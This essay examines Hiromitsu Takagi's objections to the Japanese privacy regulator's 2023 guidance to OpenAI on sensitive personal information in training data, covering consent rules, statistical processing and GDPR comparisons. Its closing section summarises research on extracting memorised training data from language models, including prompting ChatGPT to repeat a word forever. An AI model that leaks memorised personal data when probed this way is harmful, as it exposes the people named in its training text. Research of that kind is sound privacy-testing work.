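# Hiromitsu Takagi's response to the Japanese privacy regulator's 2023 warning to OpenAI

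## What did the Commission tell OpenAI and the public in June 2023?

On 1 June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), the national privacy regulator, cautioned two companies in the OpenAI group, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. The next day it published a summary of its notice to OpenAI, along with advice for businesses, public bodies and ordinary people who use generative AI, which is software that produces text or images in reply to a typed request, or prompt. The Commission mainly demanded that OpenAI not acquire sensitive personal information, such as a medical history or criminal record, without the person's consent. Hiromitsu Takagi, a Japanese researcher who writes on data protection law, disputes how the Commission framed that demand and the grounds for it.

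Takagi is a senior researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. He keeps a long-running online diary, where he criticised the French regulator's guidance on machine learning in *CNIL's Misunderstanding of “Statistical Purposes” under the GDPR* (2026). He has contributed to government reviews since at least 2011, when he presented *日本における個人情報とデータプライバシーの乖離* (2011), on the gap between personal information and data privacy, to a Cabinet Office panel. In June 2024 he sent the Commission *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直し令和6年に対する意見* (2024), an opinion on its three-yearly review of Japan's personal information protection law. In slides for another government panel, *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (2025), he described that opinion as pointing out over-regulation of data use and generative AI.

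### The Act and its terms

The Commission enforces the 2003 Act on the Protection of Personal Information (the Act). The Prime Minister appoints the Commission's chairperson and eight commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament, and they exercise their powers independently. According to the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, 2003), the Act's purpose is to protect individuals' rights and interests with due regard to the usefulness of personal information, including for new industries.

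"Personal information" is information about a living individual that can identify them through a name, a date of birth or some other description, including when it can easily be matched with other information to identify them. "Personal data" is narrower and means personal information in a database organised so that users can look up particular people. A hospital's patient register consists of personal data. A blog post that names a neighbour and mentions their diabetes contains personal information, but until someone puts it into such a database, it is usually called scattered information (*sanzai jōhō*).

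A rule's scope depends on whether it refers to personal data or personal information. The duty to keep information secure (Article 23) and the ban on passing it to third parties without consent (Article 27) cover only personal data. The limits on purpose (Article 18), the rules on acquisition (Article 20) and the duty to announce purposes (Article 21) cover all personal information, including the blog post. These rules apply to any business that uses a database of people in its work, such as a company with a searchable customer list. Such a business must follow Articles 18, 20 and 21 even for personal information outside the database.

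Sensitive personal information (*yōhairyo kojin jōhō*) is a subset of personal information. The Act lists race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime, and lets the cabinet add other categories. All of these categories require special care to avoid causing "unjust discrimination, prejudice or other disadvantages".

A business may acquire ordinary personal information without the person's consent, as long as it does not use deception or other wrongful means and makes its purpose known. Article 20(2) forbids a business to acquire sensitive information without the person's prior consent. Much depends here on what "acquire" (*shutoku*) means, but the Act's two main lists of definitions, in Articles 2 and 16, do not include the word.

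Article 20(2) has eight exceptions. A business needs no consent where:

1. a law or regulation provides for the acquisition;
2. someone's life, wellbeing or property needs protection and consent is hard to obtain;
3. public health or the healthy development of children specially requires it and consent is hard to obtain;
4. the business has to help a public authority with its legal tasks and asking for consent would probably get in the way;
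5. the business is an academic research institution and needs the information for research;
6. it acquires the information from such an institution for joint research;
7. certain parties have already made the information public;
8. the cabinet has prescribed the case as equivalent to one of these.

Both research exceptions fall away where there is a risk of unjustly infringing individual rights.

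The seventh exception matters most for text from the web. It covers only information made public by the person concerned, national or local government, academic research institutions, the bodies in Article 57(1) (the press, professional writers, religious organisations and political organisations), or anyone the Commission adds by order. It is not enough that anyone can read the page. A company may acquire a patient's own public account of an illness, or a newspaper's report of a conviction, without consent. If a stranger posts the same facts about someone else on a message board, the company needs consent because the stranger is not on the Act's own list.

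A program that copies web pages in bulk takes in pages of both kinds. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, an article in the communications ministry's journal, the law scholar Kurita wrote that strict compliance would require the developer to judge whether each piece of information was sensitive, work out whom it concerned and get that person's consent beforehand, a burden that could prevent AI development. This consent rule was in force in June 2023. On 7 April 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would reform it, and *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's effects on generative AI.

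### The notice to OpenAI

Italy's regulator acted first, ordering a temporary halt to ChatGPT in the country on 30 March 2023. It lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI had made most of the changes it wanted, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on foreign regulators, *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*. One requirement was that OpenAI use either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' personal data, including sensitive data.

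The Commission's release of 2 June 2023, *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*, summarizes its notice to OpenAI under only two headings: the acquisition of sensitive personal information and the notification of purposes.

Under the first heading, the Commission told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information about ChatGPT users or anyone else without prior consent, unless an exception in Article 20(2) applied. Because this includes non-users, it covers information collected from the web. OpenAI could ask users for consent when they sign up, but it may never have dealt with someone whose illness a third party has described on a web page.

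The Commission then set out four measures for the collection of training data:

1. OpenAI is to make the necessary efforts to keep sensitive personal information out of what it collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, it is to take steps to reduce, as far as it can, any sensitive information that may have got in.
3. If it nevertheless discovers sensitive information in the collected material, it is to delete that information or make the individual unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
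4. If the person concerned, or a body such as the Commission, asks or instructs it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, it is to comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The first two steps require OpenAI to make an effort, without stating how successful it must be. The third is firmer, but it applies only once OpenAI has discovered the sensitive information. The fourth lets a person ask OpenAI not to collect data from a given site, so the person must already know about the site. The summary has no corresponding step for sensitive information discovered after the dataset exists or the model has finished training. Within days, privacy experts wondered whether OpenAI could identify and delete one individual's sensitive information at that stage at all, according to *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more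 scrutiny*, a report for the news service MLex (Sakamaki, 2023).

The verb also changes between the general ban, which uses "acquire" as Article 20(2) does, and the four measures, which use "collect" (*shūshū*). Measures 2 and 3 make sense only if OpenAI will receive some sensitive information without consent. If receiving it counts as acquiring it, OpenAI has broken the rule before it starts removing anything. The Commission may have thought that OpenAI had not yet acquired the material while still filtering it, or it may have thought that OpenAI had broken the rule but been satisfied with a prompt fix. The published summary doesn't make clear which. Yoichiro Itakura, a privacy lawyer whom Sakamaki interviewed, took the first view. In his reading, the Commission let OpenAI collect the information but forbade it to acquire it, which seemed to him lenient by the Commission's existing rules.

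The last item under this heading concerns users who choose not to let OpenAI train on their prompts. If such a user enters sensitive personal information, OpenAI is not to handle it without a legitimate reason. The Japanese verb covers every kind of handling, so answering the prompt presumably counts as a legitimate reason.

Under the second heading, the Commission told OpenAI to notify people of the purposes for which it uses personal information, or to publish those purposes, in Japanese. This applies to both users and non-users. The duty comes from Article 21(1), which does not mention a language, so the requirement to use Japanese is the Commission's own application of it.

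### The cautions to everyone else

The same release contained general cautions about what people type into these services. The Commission wrote that it was weighing the protection of individuals against the technology's public benefits, including innovation, productivity, better education and help with problems such as climate change.

The Commission told businesses that, before entering a prompt containing personal information, they should make sure that doing so is necessary for the purpose they have specified for that information. It also warned that a business may breach the Act if it enters personal data, a narrower category than personal information, without the person's consent and the provider uses that data for anything beyond producing the reply. The business should therefore check, for instance, that the provider will not use the data for machine learning. The Commission did not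 say which provision a business might breach, but the extracts it attached include Article 27(1), which bans giving personal data to third parties without consent.

The Commission gave public bodies nearly the same advice in stricter terms, saying they should use or provide personal information only to the minimum extent necessary for the purpose. They too should check that the provider will not train on the personal information they hold.

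The Commission warned ordinary users that a generative AI service may train on what they enter, link it statistically with other information and later reproduce it in an answer, correctly or incorrectly. It also warned that a fluent answer may contain false information about a person, because the software composes sentences from probabilistic correlations. It advised users to read the provider's terms and privacy policy and judge for themselves.

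### Legal force and reception

The Commission issued the OpenAI notice under Article 147, which allows it to give businesses "necessary guidance and advice". This is the mildest step it can take. Under Article 148, it can issue a recommendation only if a business has violated one of the listed provisions, which include Article 20, and individual rights need protection. It can then issue an order if the business ignores the recommendation without legitimate grounds and a serious infringement is imminent. In urgent cases, where a violation is already seriously harming individual rights, the Commission can order a business to stop without a prior recommendation.

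The Commission told the press that it had not confirmed any specific violation, The Japan Times reported. It described the notice as a response to the concerns it had clearly recognised so far, and said it might take further action if new ones appeared. Because the notice was guidance rather than a recommendation, the Commission did not have to find a violation, and so did not have to take a position on whether OpenAI's gathering of web text had amounted to acquisition.

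English accounts described the notice somewhat differently. The Commission called it *chūi kanki*, a call for attention. The Reuters story, which SCMP ran as *Japan privacy watchdog warns ChatGPT-maker OpenAI about user data*, described it as a warning not to "collect" sensitive data without permission. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), a newsletter from the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, correctly called it guidance but also summarised the ban as one on collecting. A reader of either would have missed the difference between the two verbs.

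Sakamaki called the notice "only a slap on the hand", though it made the Commission the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI. The experts she interviewed disagreed about its merits but agreed that the Commission probably acted because its chairperson was about to host the data protection authorities of the G7 countries and Japan did not want to seem indifferent. The lawyer Ryoji Mori could not see why the guidance covered only machine learning and left out the data in prompts and answers generally. Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor at Chuo University, questioned why the Commission had targeted sensitive information. He said the same reasoning, taken further, could lead to over-regulation of the use of sensitive data from websites in general, including by Google's search engine. Itakura thought the problem was older than ChatGPT. He said the Commission had long avoided clarifying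 when the Act allows someone to search Google for a politician's illness without the politician's consent.

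## What did Takagi object to in the notice?

Itakura wanted the Commission to clarify when looking up someone's illness counts as acquiring that information. Takagi goes further and argues that web text copied to train a language model like the one behind ChatGPT should not come under the consent rule at all. No commentary of his from June 2023 has been found, so the objections below date from June 2024 to February 2026. In them, he mostly attacks the rule the Commission applied and rarely mentions OpenAI.

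Takagi put his case to the Commission in the submission of June 2024, answered its follow-up questions that November, and presented his slides to the government panel on 21 January 2025. On 28 January 2026 he posted in his diary a long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had given Claude three of his submissions and asked it to assess *The Great Scrape*, an article on web copying and privacy by the American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog. Claude quoted the June 2024 submission several times, and its own commentary around the quotations takes Takagi's side throughout.

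### Text that nobody has filed under a name

Takagi is plainest in the January 2025 slides, placing personal information that is not personal data outside regulation and giving two examples. One is the faces that a self-driving car's sensors incidentally capture. The other is the text and images in web pages that a developer crawls, or copies automatically in bulk, to train generative AI. The car records a pedestrian's face to avoid hitting her, and nobody compiles a record about her. In Takagi's view, a developer who copies a page to train a model on its language is in the same position, even if the page mentions someone's illness.

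Takagi's reasons are historical. The Act follows the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a government witness told the Japanese parliament. A first draft of those guidelines, from October 1978, took its definition of automatic processing from an international standard on computing vocabulary, which defines data processing as "the systematic performance of operations upon data". By this definition, word processing on a computer isn't data processing. Takagi concludes that the guidelines, and the laws based on them, concern information that someone has organised for systematic use.

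Training is also systematic, since it puts billions of pages through the same operations, but Takagi's journal articles, which Claude quoted in the same exchange, suggest a reply to this objection. Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984 counted an operation as processing only if the user performed it "by reference to the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. Training software handles a sentence about a neighbour's diabetes the same way as a recipe, without looking anyone up.

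In the June 2024 submission, Takagi added the technical argument that training breaks down the meaning of sentences and spreads it across a high-dimensional space, rather than recording the sentences as they were entered. He also drew a parallel with Japanese copyright law, which permits some uses of a work where the purpose is not to enjoy what it expresses. Training on a copyrighted work does not automatically infringe the copyright, and in his view training on personal information does not automatically harm the person either. The parallel is a stronger argument for changing the law than for reinterpreting it, because the Copyright Act has an express provision for such uses and Article 20(2) of the personal information Act does not.

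Takagi also separates acquisition from collection, but not in the way the Commission's notice seems to. In his slides, acquisition concerns how someone obtains information, and collection concerns its content. He adds that the OECD guidelines require lawful means but not limits on collection. This is a bold reading, because the guidelines' first principle begins "There should be limits to the collection of personal data". His distinction explains why he dislikes Article 20(2), which uses the word "acquire" but restricts a business according to what the information is about.

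### The same diagnosis in two places

Suppose a blogger writes a post that gives a neighbour's full name and mentions that the neighbour has diabetes. An AI developer's crawler copies the post along with millions of other pages. The developer also receives a clinic's patient list, which is searchable by name and includes the same diagnosis for the neighbour.

| | Crawled blog post | Searchable patient list |
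|---|---|---|
| Status under the Act | Personal information (scattered) | Personal data |
| Does the developer need consent under Article 20(2)? | Yes, if copying the page is "acquiring" the diagnosis | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Do the security and transfer rules (Articles 23 and 27) apply? | No | Yes |
| Takagi's position in January 2025 | Outside regulation | Inside regulation |

The post's legal status can change even if its text stays the same. If the developer runs a program over the crawled pages to pull names and illnesses into a table, the result is much like the clinic's list. In his slides, Takagi brings scattered information under the law from the moment someone sets out to process it systematically. He calls that cut-off a policy choice. Claude's critique draws a similar line between an ordinary crawl and Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition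 database from photographs on the web.

Takagi's cut-off is a problem because it depends on what the developer intends. A company could crawl pages for training, keep them and decide a year later to build the table. Under Takagi's approach, the law would apply only then, when the copies were already on the company's servers. A rule that applies when pages are copied avoids this problem, but it also covers every developer who never builds a table.

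### What Article 20(2) covers as written

Article 20(2) of the Act covers sensitive personal information whether or not it is in a database, so Takagi's distinction differs from the Act's. A court would have trouble reading the narrower term "personal data" into the article.

Takagi concedes much of this himself. In the slides he argues that Japan's 1988 law for government bodies followed the OECD approach, and that the drafters of the 2003 Act then got it wrong. In his view the Act only just keeps to that approach, because it limits some duties to information that forms part of a database. The consent rule is not limited in this way. He also says his June 2024 submission pointed out that the *current law* over-regulates generative AI, which makes sense only if the current law covers it. His statement that crawled text is "outside regulation" is therefore best read as a claim about what a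 data protection law is for and what Japan's should say.

One of his constitutional arguments has the same limit. In a journal article that Claude quoted, Takagi warned that regulating the disclosure of scattered information would restrict free expression almost completely and might be unconstitutional. The Act already avoids that result for disclosure, since Article 27 covers only personal data, but its rules on acquisition are drafted less carefully.

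The word "acquire" is more open to interpretation. According to the Commission's general guidelines, a business that merely views personal information on the internet, without transcribing it, has not acquired it. The Commission's published answers to common questions add that a business may have acquired the information if it copies it into a searchable form, or downloads a file and makes a database from it. A crawler does more than view, because it stores a copy. But both of the Commission's examples of copying produce something that people can search, and a store of raw pages waiting for a training run may not be searchable by person. A developer could therefore argue that the guidance doesn't settle its case. That argument would be narrower than Takagi's and would accept the Act as it stands.

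The exceptions to the rule suggest that it does cover incidental images. The cabinet can add to the list of exceptions in Article 20(2), and it has exempted sensitive information that is obvious from someone's appearance when a business sees or films them. A shop's camera can record a customer in a wheelchair without asking, for example. If incidental images fell outside the rule anyway, as Takagi's self-driving car example suggests, the cabinet would hardly have needed to exempt them. It has made no similar exemption for text.

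Another possible argument relies on the Commission's treatment of cloud storage. When a company stores personal data on a cloud provider's servers, the Commission does not treat this as giving the data to a third party if the arrangement is that the provider will not handle the personal data. According to Claude's critique, Takagi raised the question of whether this position is consistent in a submission of February 2025, and Claude suggested that training might be interpreted the same way. But the cloud rule concerns the transfer of personal data. Extending it to the acquisition of personal information would need a separate argument that a business can store a sentence without acquiring the information in it.

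### The Commission's grounds

The Commission did not publish its reasoning on these points. In its release of 2 June 2023, it based the ban on Article 20(2) but did not explain when a crawler that copies a page counts as having acquired the facts on it.

The gap is more awkward because search engines have crawled pages about people's illnesses and convictions for decades and, according to Claude's critique, the Commission has never treated this as a problem. Miyashita warned in 2023 that the notice's reasoning could extend to Google. The Commission's silence does not show that search engines comply with the Act, but it does mean that the Commission should have either explained why OpenAI's crawler was different or admitted that it was not.

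Takagi objects more deeply to a rule that depends on the type of information. In the slides he recalls that French and other delegates, citing discrimination, wanted the OECD guidelines to include a special category for sensitive data. The American delegation repeatedly replied that the need for protection comes from the purpose and use of information rather than its nature, and the final guidelines did not include the category. In November 2024 he made a similar argument to the Commission, that discrimination comes from decisions based on data irrelevant to their purpose. By February 2026 he was writing that special categories are unnecessary.

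His slides also quote the best reply to this, from the European Commission's 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. The Commission accepted that the danger to privacy generally comes from the context in which data is processed, but added that member states broadly agreed that some categories carry a risk whatever the context. Article 20(2) rests on the same judgement. If a company copies and then leaks someone's HIV status, that person has been harmed even if nobody uses the information to decide anything about them.

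In June 2024 Takagi also told the Commission, in a passage quoted by Claude, that it should instead take issue with generative AI that does not hold back improper output about individuals. This is the closest he comes to correcting the notice, whose four measures on training data all concern the data OpenAI takes in.

Those measures fit poorly with the ban, even if one rejects Takagi's theory. Press summaries repeated the tension without comment. Reuters' *Japan privacy watchdog warns ChatGPT-maker OpenAI on user data* (2023) reported that OpenAI must not collect sensitive data without permission, and in the next sentence that it should minimise the sensitive data it collects. Mondaq's *Japanese privacy regulator cautioned businesses regarding issues relating to generative AI services* described a call to prevent "the collection or retention" of such data, which suggests that preventing either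 would be enough.

Each way of reconciling the ban with the measures has a problem, though Takagi is not on record as making this point. If OpenAI acquires the blogger's sentence only when it builds the training dataset, Article 20(2) does not tie acquisition to a dataset, and a training dataset is no more organised by person than the raw pages were. If OpenAI acquires the sentence as soon as it copies the page, the Commission told the company how to behave after breaking a rule that it had no practical way to follow for most of the web. Takagi would prefer that crawling for training never count as acquisition, but the first three measures would then have no basis in Article 20(2), so the Commission cannot have meant that.

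### Lawyers who accept that the rule covers crawling

In calling the notice lenient by existing rules, Itakura assumed that those rules already covered OpenAI's crawler. Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, explains this reading more fully in his 2025 article. He divides AI development into collecting the data, turning it into a training dataset and building the model, and he applies the consent rule to any sensitive personal information used in these steps.

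Kurita dislikes the result nearly as much as Takagi does. Besides the prohibitive cost, he reports a concern that constant, detailed requests would make consent an empty formality and defeat its purpose of supporting people's autonomy. He is also wary of letting people remove particular information from training, which could help disinformation spread and make AI systems less accurate and more prone to hallucination (presenting something false as fact). That worry applies directly to the fourth measure in the notice, which lets a person ask OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from a given site.

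The two men therefore disagree less about policy than about what the problem is. Kurita thinks the consent rule applies to crawling but is too burdensome, while Takagi thinks crawled text is not the kind of thing such a law should regulate. Kurita's account is closer to the wording of the Act. It also implies that any business subject to the Act that trained a model on a broad sample of the Japanese web has very probably broken the consent rule.

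### Is Japan stricter than the EU?

In the January 2025 slides, Takagi also claims that Japan limits private businesses' acquisition of sensitive information more strictly than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. He lists this among points that people in Japan get wrong, along with the point that consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. The latter has limited relevance to sensitive data, because Article 9 of the GDPR separately bans processing health data and other special categories, and a company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions.

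On paper, neither law is stricter in every respect. The GDPR's ban is wider because it covers storing and using sensitive data as well as obtaining it. The GDPR's exception for public information is narrower and covers only what the person has "manifestly made public". Japan's exception also covers information that the press or a government body has published.

Takagi has a better case on statistics. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data for statistical purposes where EU or national law provides for it, and does not limit this to universities. Japan's research exceptions cover only academic institutions and their partners in joint research. This difference helps an AI developer only if training counts as statistics, and the French regulator said in April 2024 that it does not.

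He also argues that the GDPR covers less than Japanese readers suppose. Under Article 2 it applies to automated processing and to structured files, and he insists that "automated" means more than electronic. He cites a 1997 commentary by the German jurists Dammann and Simitis on the GDPR's predecessor. They wrote that recording and playing back video is not automated processing unless the system can distinguish different people's data and control the processing accordingly.

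Later legal authority is against him. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that Google's search engine collects and processes personal data when it crawls the web. In *スクレイピングに関する法的論点及び各国動向*, a newsletter on web scraping, Ishikawa, Mizui and Yamamoto (2025) of the Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi take the view that the GDPR applies to obtaining personal data this way. They define scraping as fetching pages with a crawler and then extracting and reshaping the data on a given topic, and they count gathering AI training data as an example. Claude, by contrast, criticizes Solove and Hartzog for treating crawling and scraping as one activity.

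Italy's regulator let OpenAI rely on either consent or legitimate interest to train on users' personal data. This does not show that the EU is more lenient than Japan, because legitimate interest does not lift the GDPR's separate ban on sensitive data in Article 9. Takagi himself has described a point on which the EU is stricter. In February 2026 he complained that the GDPR regulates special categories in such detail that developers could not use the data to test AI models for bias until the EU's AI Act added an exception. Japan's Article 20(2) would not stop a Japanese company from running that test on sensitive information it had already acquired lawfully.

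## Why does Takagi think collecting training data is the wrong target?

Takagi thinks data protection law exists to make organisations take proper decisions about people, such as how much credit a lender offers a customer or which applicants an employer interviews. A developer who copies a web page to train a language model makes no such decision about the people the page mentions. In Takagi's view, a regulator who wants to protect them should look at how people later use the model.

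Takagi set out the theory in slides from January 2025 and applied it to machine learning in his diary on 11 February 2026. Claude drafted the February text under his direction, and he published an abridged log of the prompts with it.

### Decisions and relevance

The slides start from Article 1 of the Act, which protects individuals' "rights and interests" rather than their information. Takagi thinks the core interest is in appropriate decisions. An organisation makes a decision, in his sense, when it evaluates people from data about them and treats them differently as a result. He is concerned with systematic decisions, such as a lender scoring all its customers in the same way, and not with someone looking up one person once.

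An appropriate decision needs a sound formula and data that are accurate, complete, up to date and, above all, relevant. Under the relevance principle, every item of data must have a rational connection to the purpose of the decision.

In Takagi's example, a lender infers customers' favourite genres of music from their listening histories and uses them to set credit limits. Even if fans of one genre did repay their loans less often, Takagi would still call musical taste irrelevant, because it has no logical connection with the ability to repay.

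This rule is demanding for machine learning, which works by finding correlations. Takagi gives little guidance on harder cases. In February 2026 he wrote that relevance is the test of whether an insurer may charge more in certain postcodes, but he did not say whether the insurer would pass it.

Takagi compares the rule to constitutional equality. American courts ask whether a law's different treatment of groups is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and he wants regulators to ask much the same about a company's scoring system. Discrimination, in this sense, means treating people differently based on irrelevant data, whether or not anyone dislikes them.

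### What the other rules are for

Takagi sees most of the law's familiar rules as ways of preventing bad decisions. Data that suit one decision may be wrong for another, so the law requires a business to keep to the purpose it has stated. A business that passes data on cannot be sure what the recipient will do with them, so the law limits sharing. The law also requires security, because a leak would defeat that limit. People can ask to see and correct their data because they are well placed to notice mistakes.

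If these rules are only means, nobody has an independent right to stop a business from sharing data without consent. The law can allow sharing and new uses if it guarantees that they won't lead to decisions about the individuals.

Takagi treats confidentiality, freedom from unwanted marketing and protection of private life as secondary interests that the rules often serve but were not designed for. He rejects control over one's own information as an aim, and says Japanese legal scholars have been wrong about this for fifty years.

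### The historical evidence

Takagi traces the relevance principle to *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The report is famous for five principles of fair information practice, none of which mentions relevance. Takagi finds it in the seventh of eight safeguards that put the fifth principle into practice. That safeguard requires an organisation to keep its data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough to ensure fair decisions about a person's rights, opportunities or benefits. He thinks later readers missed the requirement because it was not among the five principles.

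The HEW report also warned against "statistical stereotyping", or assuming that each member of a group will behave as the group's statistics predict. Concern about profiling (using data to infer what someone is like or will do) therefore long predates modern machine learning.

The second of the OECD's 1980 privacy principles requires personal data to be relevant to the purpose an organisation uses them for. According to Takagi, a Japanese translation by JIPDEC turned this into a rule that businesses should use data within the scope of their purposes. A lender could comply with the mistranslated rule, though not the original, by announcing that it uses listening histories to set credit limits. Takagi finds no relevance requirement in Japan's laws of 1988 and 2003.

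This is good evidence that the relevance principle is old and that Japan lost sight of it. The evidence that the principle was always the core of data protection is weaker. One of HEW's five principles says that people must be able to prevent the use of their information for a new purpose without their consent, which sounds much like control over one's information. Takagi also relies on a 1977 report by the US Privacy Protection Study Commission, which gave privacy policy three aims: less intrusion, more fairness and respect for legitimate expectations of confidentiality. Takagi's theory puts fairness at the centre and makes the other two secondary, but his summary of the report does not rank them.

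### Why a list of sensitive categories misses the danger

The music example supports the American delegation's argument at the OECD that the danger lies in how someone uses information. Musical taste is not sensitive personal information under the Act, but the lender uses it to treat people unfairly. The Act does count medical history as sensitive, though a life insurer may have a good reason to ask about it. Takagi also quotes the German Constitutional Court's 1983 judgment on the national census, which held that no data is trivial under automatic processing.

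A rule based on sensitive categories is therefore too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It requires a developer to look for illnesses in text that nobody will use to judge the patients, but does not cover the lender's playlists. Takagi would instead regulate any personal data that an organisation has arranged for systematic use, and ask what decision the data are for.

However, Japan has no general relevance rule to use instead. Takagi wants parliament to enact one, along with a right to make a business stop using irrelevant data. He also wants the Commission to intervene directly, because individuals can rarely check how a company reached its decision. In February 2026 he noted that the Act's ban on improper use, Article 19, already provides some of this protection. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an employer that unlawfully discriminates between job applicants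 by sex or nationality, but the music-loving borrower may have no anti-discrimination law to rely on.

### Training as statistics

Takagi's second argument is that training a model is statistical processing, and that there is good reason for the law to treat statistics leniently. This helps a developer who trains on organised personal data, such as a clinic's patient list, which is not covered by his argument that crawled text is scattered information and was never within the law's scope.

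Takagi relies on a 1997 recommendation of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and on the explanatory memorandum published with it. The memorandum distinguishes general decisions, such as laws and vaccination campaigns, from individual ones, such as admitting someone to a school or setting their benefits. Personal data collected for statistics may be used only for general decisions. If a woman answers a health survey, the ministry may use the results to plan vaccinations for her age group, but it may not use her answers to cut her benefits. According to the memorandum, "it is not statistical processing as such which presents a threat", but the diversion of the underlying data to another use.

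Takagi argues that training fits this pattern because it turns personal data into parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A simple regression turns thousands of patients' records into a few coefficients, while a neural network turns them into a great many, but he regards this as a difference of complexity, not of kind. The relevance principle comes in only when someone applies the model to a particular person.

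The French regulator, the CNIL, took the opposite view in guidance of April 2024. It said that processing has a statistical purpose only if it aims to produce aggregated data "for themselves", not to support later decisions, "individual or collective". Machine learning does not meet this condition because the developer builds the model to use it. Whether processing counts as statistical matters because the GDPR presumes that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected them.

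Takagi replies that the CNIL's test would disqualify nearly all statistics. Governments take censuses to plan roads and schools, and a bank can compare an applicant's income with even a published average. This is a strong objection to the guidance as worded, because the Council of Europe's memorandum expressly allows general decisions.

The GDPR itself is harder to reconcile with Takagi's argument. The EU's 1995 directive required safeguards against using "the data" for decisions about any particular individual. Recital 162, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, extends this to "this result or the personal data", and the result of statistical processing is the aggregate. Takagi concedes in his text that the most natural reading goes against him, but argues that the recital only explains why statistics get lenient treatment and does not define them. He adds that the wording first appeared between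 the Council drafts of 20 November and 15 December 2015, and that the available records contain no evidence of an intention to change the earlier rule. Those records don't establish that the wording was a slip either, though he calls it one in the published prompts.

Takagi adds that the CNIL's reading protects nobody, because a developer can carry out the same training on another legal basis with more paperwork. This is slightly overstated, because a developer that relies on legitimate interest has to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, and theirs may outweigh it.

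Japanese critics had raised a similar doubt. In November 2023 Masahiro Sogabe, a law professor at Kyoto University, commented that organisations may use trained parameters to profile individuals, which is not necessarily true of statistics. Takagi answers that nobody can judge a person from parameters or an average alone. The bank also needs the applicant's income, and the law can regulate how the bank uses it.

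Takagi holds this view even when the developer's motives are bad. A 2022 report by the Commission's secretariat gives an example of improper use in which a developer trains an AI system on pseudonymised personal information (data with direct identifiers replaced) to help someone discriminate unlawfully. Takagi says the example is misguided and needs correcting, because the harm comes from the data about the victims that someone later feeds into the system. Many people would still prefer to stop the developer before the system is built.

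The lawyer Yuki Kuroda argued that collecting statistics might itself do harm, citing a paper which suggested that counting circumcisions in a Danish database could discourage a religious practice. Takagi replies that publishing controversial statistics is free expression, and that monitoring people is a separate matter, covered by the rule on proper means of acquisition. So he accepts that some harms involve no decision, but leaves them to other rules.

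### Safeguards and the individual's say

Takagi would still regulate those who use personal data for statistics. In the slides, he would free them from the duties to answer access and correction requests and to keep the data relevant and accurate. They would still have to keep the data secure, and the law would have to bar them from using it to make decisions about the individuals. Pseudonymised data would remain covered because someone could still use it to treat people differently.

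These safeguards apply to personal data like the clinic's list. Takagi thinks the law does not cover crawled text at all, so a developer storing raw web pages would apparently have neither duty until it set out to organise them by person.

Ryoji Mori, one of the lawyers who commented on the OpenAI notice in 2023, thinks legal safeguards are not enough without the individual's involvement. As Takagi quotes him, Mori calls that involvement an important part of proper handling, not merely a means to it. He accepts that aggregation may need separate treatment, but says an organisation often takes another step first, such as sharing the data with another company or building profiles of people that it then aggregates. Mori thinks the people concerned need a say at that earlier step.

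Takagi complains that Mori introduces the point with "needless to say" and gives no reason for it. Takagi sees no risk in profiling people and then aggregating the results, because he thinks the danger comes from making decisions about someone, not from generating information about them. He concedes more about sharing, agreeing that the law must bind the recipient to the statistical purpose and stop it from passing the data on.

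That leaves a narrower disagreement about the clinic's patient list. Mori would involve the patients before the clinic gives the list to a developer, which depends on patients understanding what they are agreeing to. Takagi would let the clinic share the list under a legal ban on other uses, but someone would have to enforce the ban, and patients who do not know about the transfer cannot report a breach.

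Takagi doubts that people can manage their own data. He criticizes MyDataJapan, a group that wants people to control their data, and calls its position the logic of the strong because it assumes people have the knowledge and time to do so. Defenders of informational self-determination, the right to decide what others do with information about oneself, could reply that people can have a right without being good at using it.

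German lawyers usually trace the right to informational self-determination to the 1983 census judgment. Takagi reads the judgment as mainly about preventing others from using data to determine a person's life. He also describes South Korea, where the Constitutional Court recognised the right in 2005. A 2020 reform there allowed pseudonymised data to be used for statistics and research without consent. Civic groups complained that the reform had gutted the right, but the court rejected their complaint in 2023. A country can therefore recognise the right and still make an exception for statistics.

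The Commission heard a similar range of views in November and December 2024, when its staff interviewed 11 experts, including Takagi and Mori, and 17 organisations. According to the secretariat's summary, most of those who discussed generative AI saw no need to involve individuals in training, though some wanted people to have a say. Takagi's theory, which puts decisions first, had less support than his conclusion about training, because most speakers thought the law should balance several risks, including a person's lack of control over their data.

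### Models that repeat what they have read

The majority at the hearings assumed that training produces parameters containing no personal information, but experiments on language models cast doubt on this. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and came from a single training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages, using methods such as asking it to repeat one word forever. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, though even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

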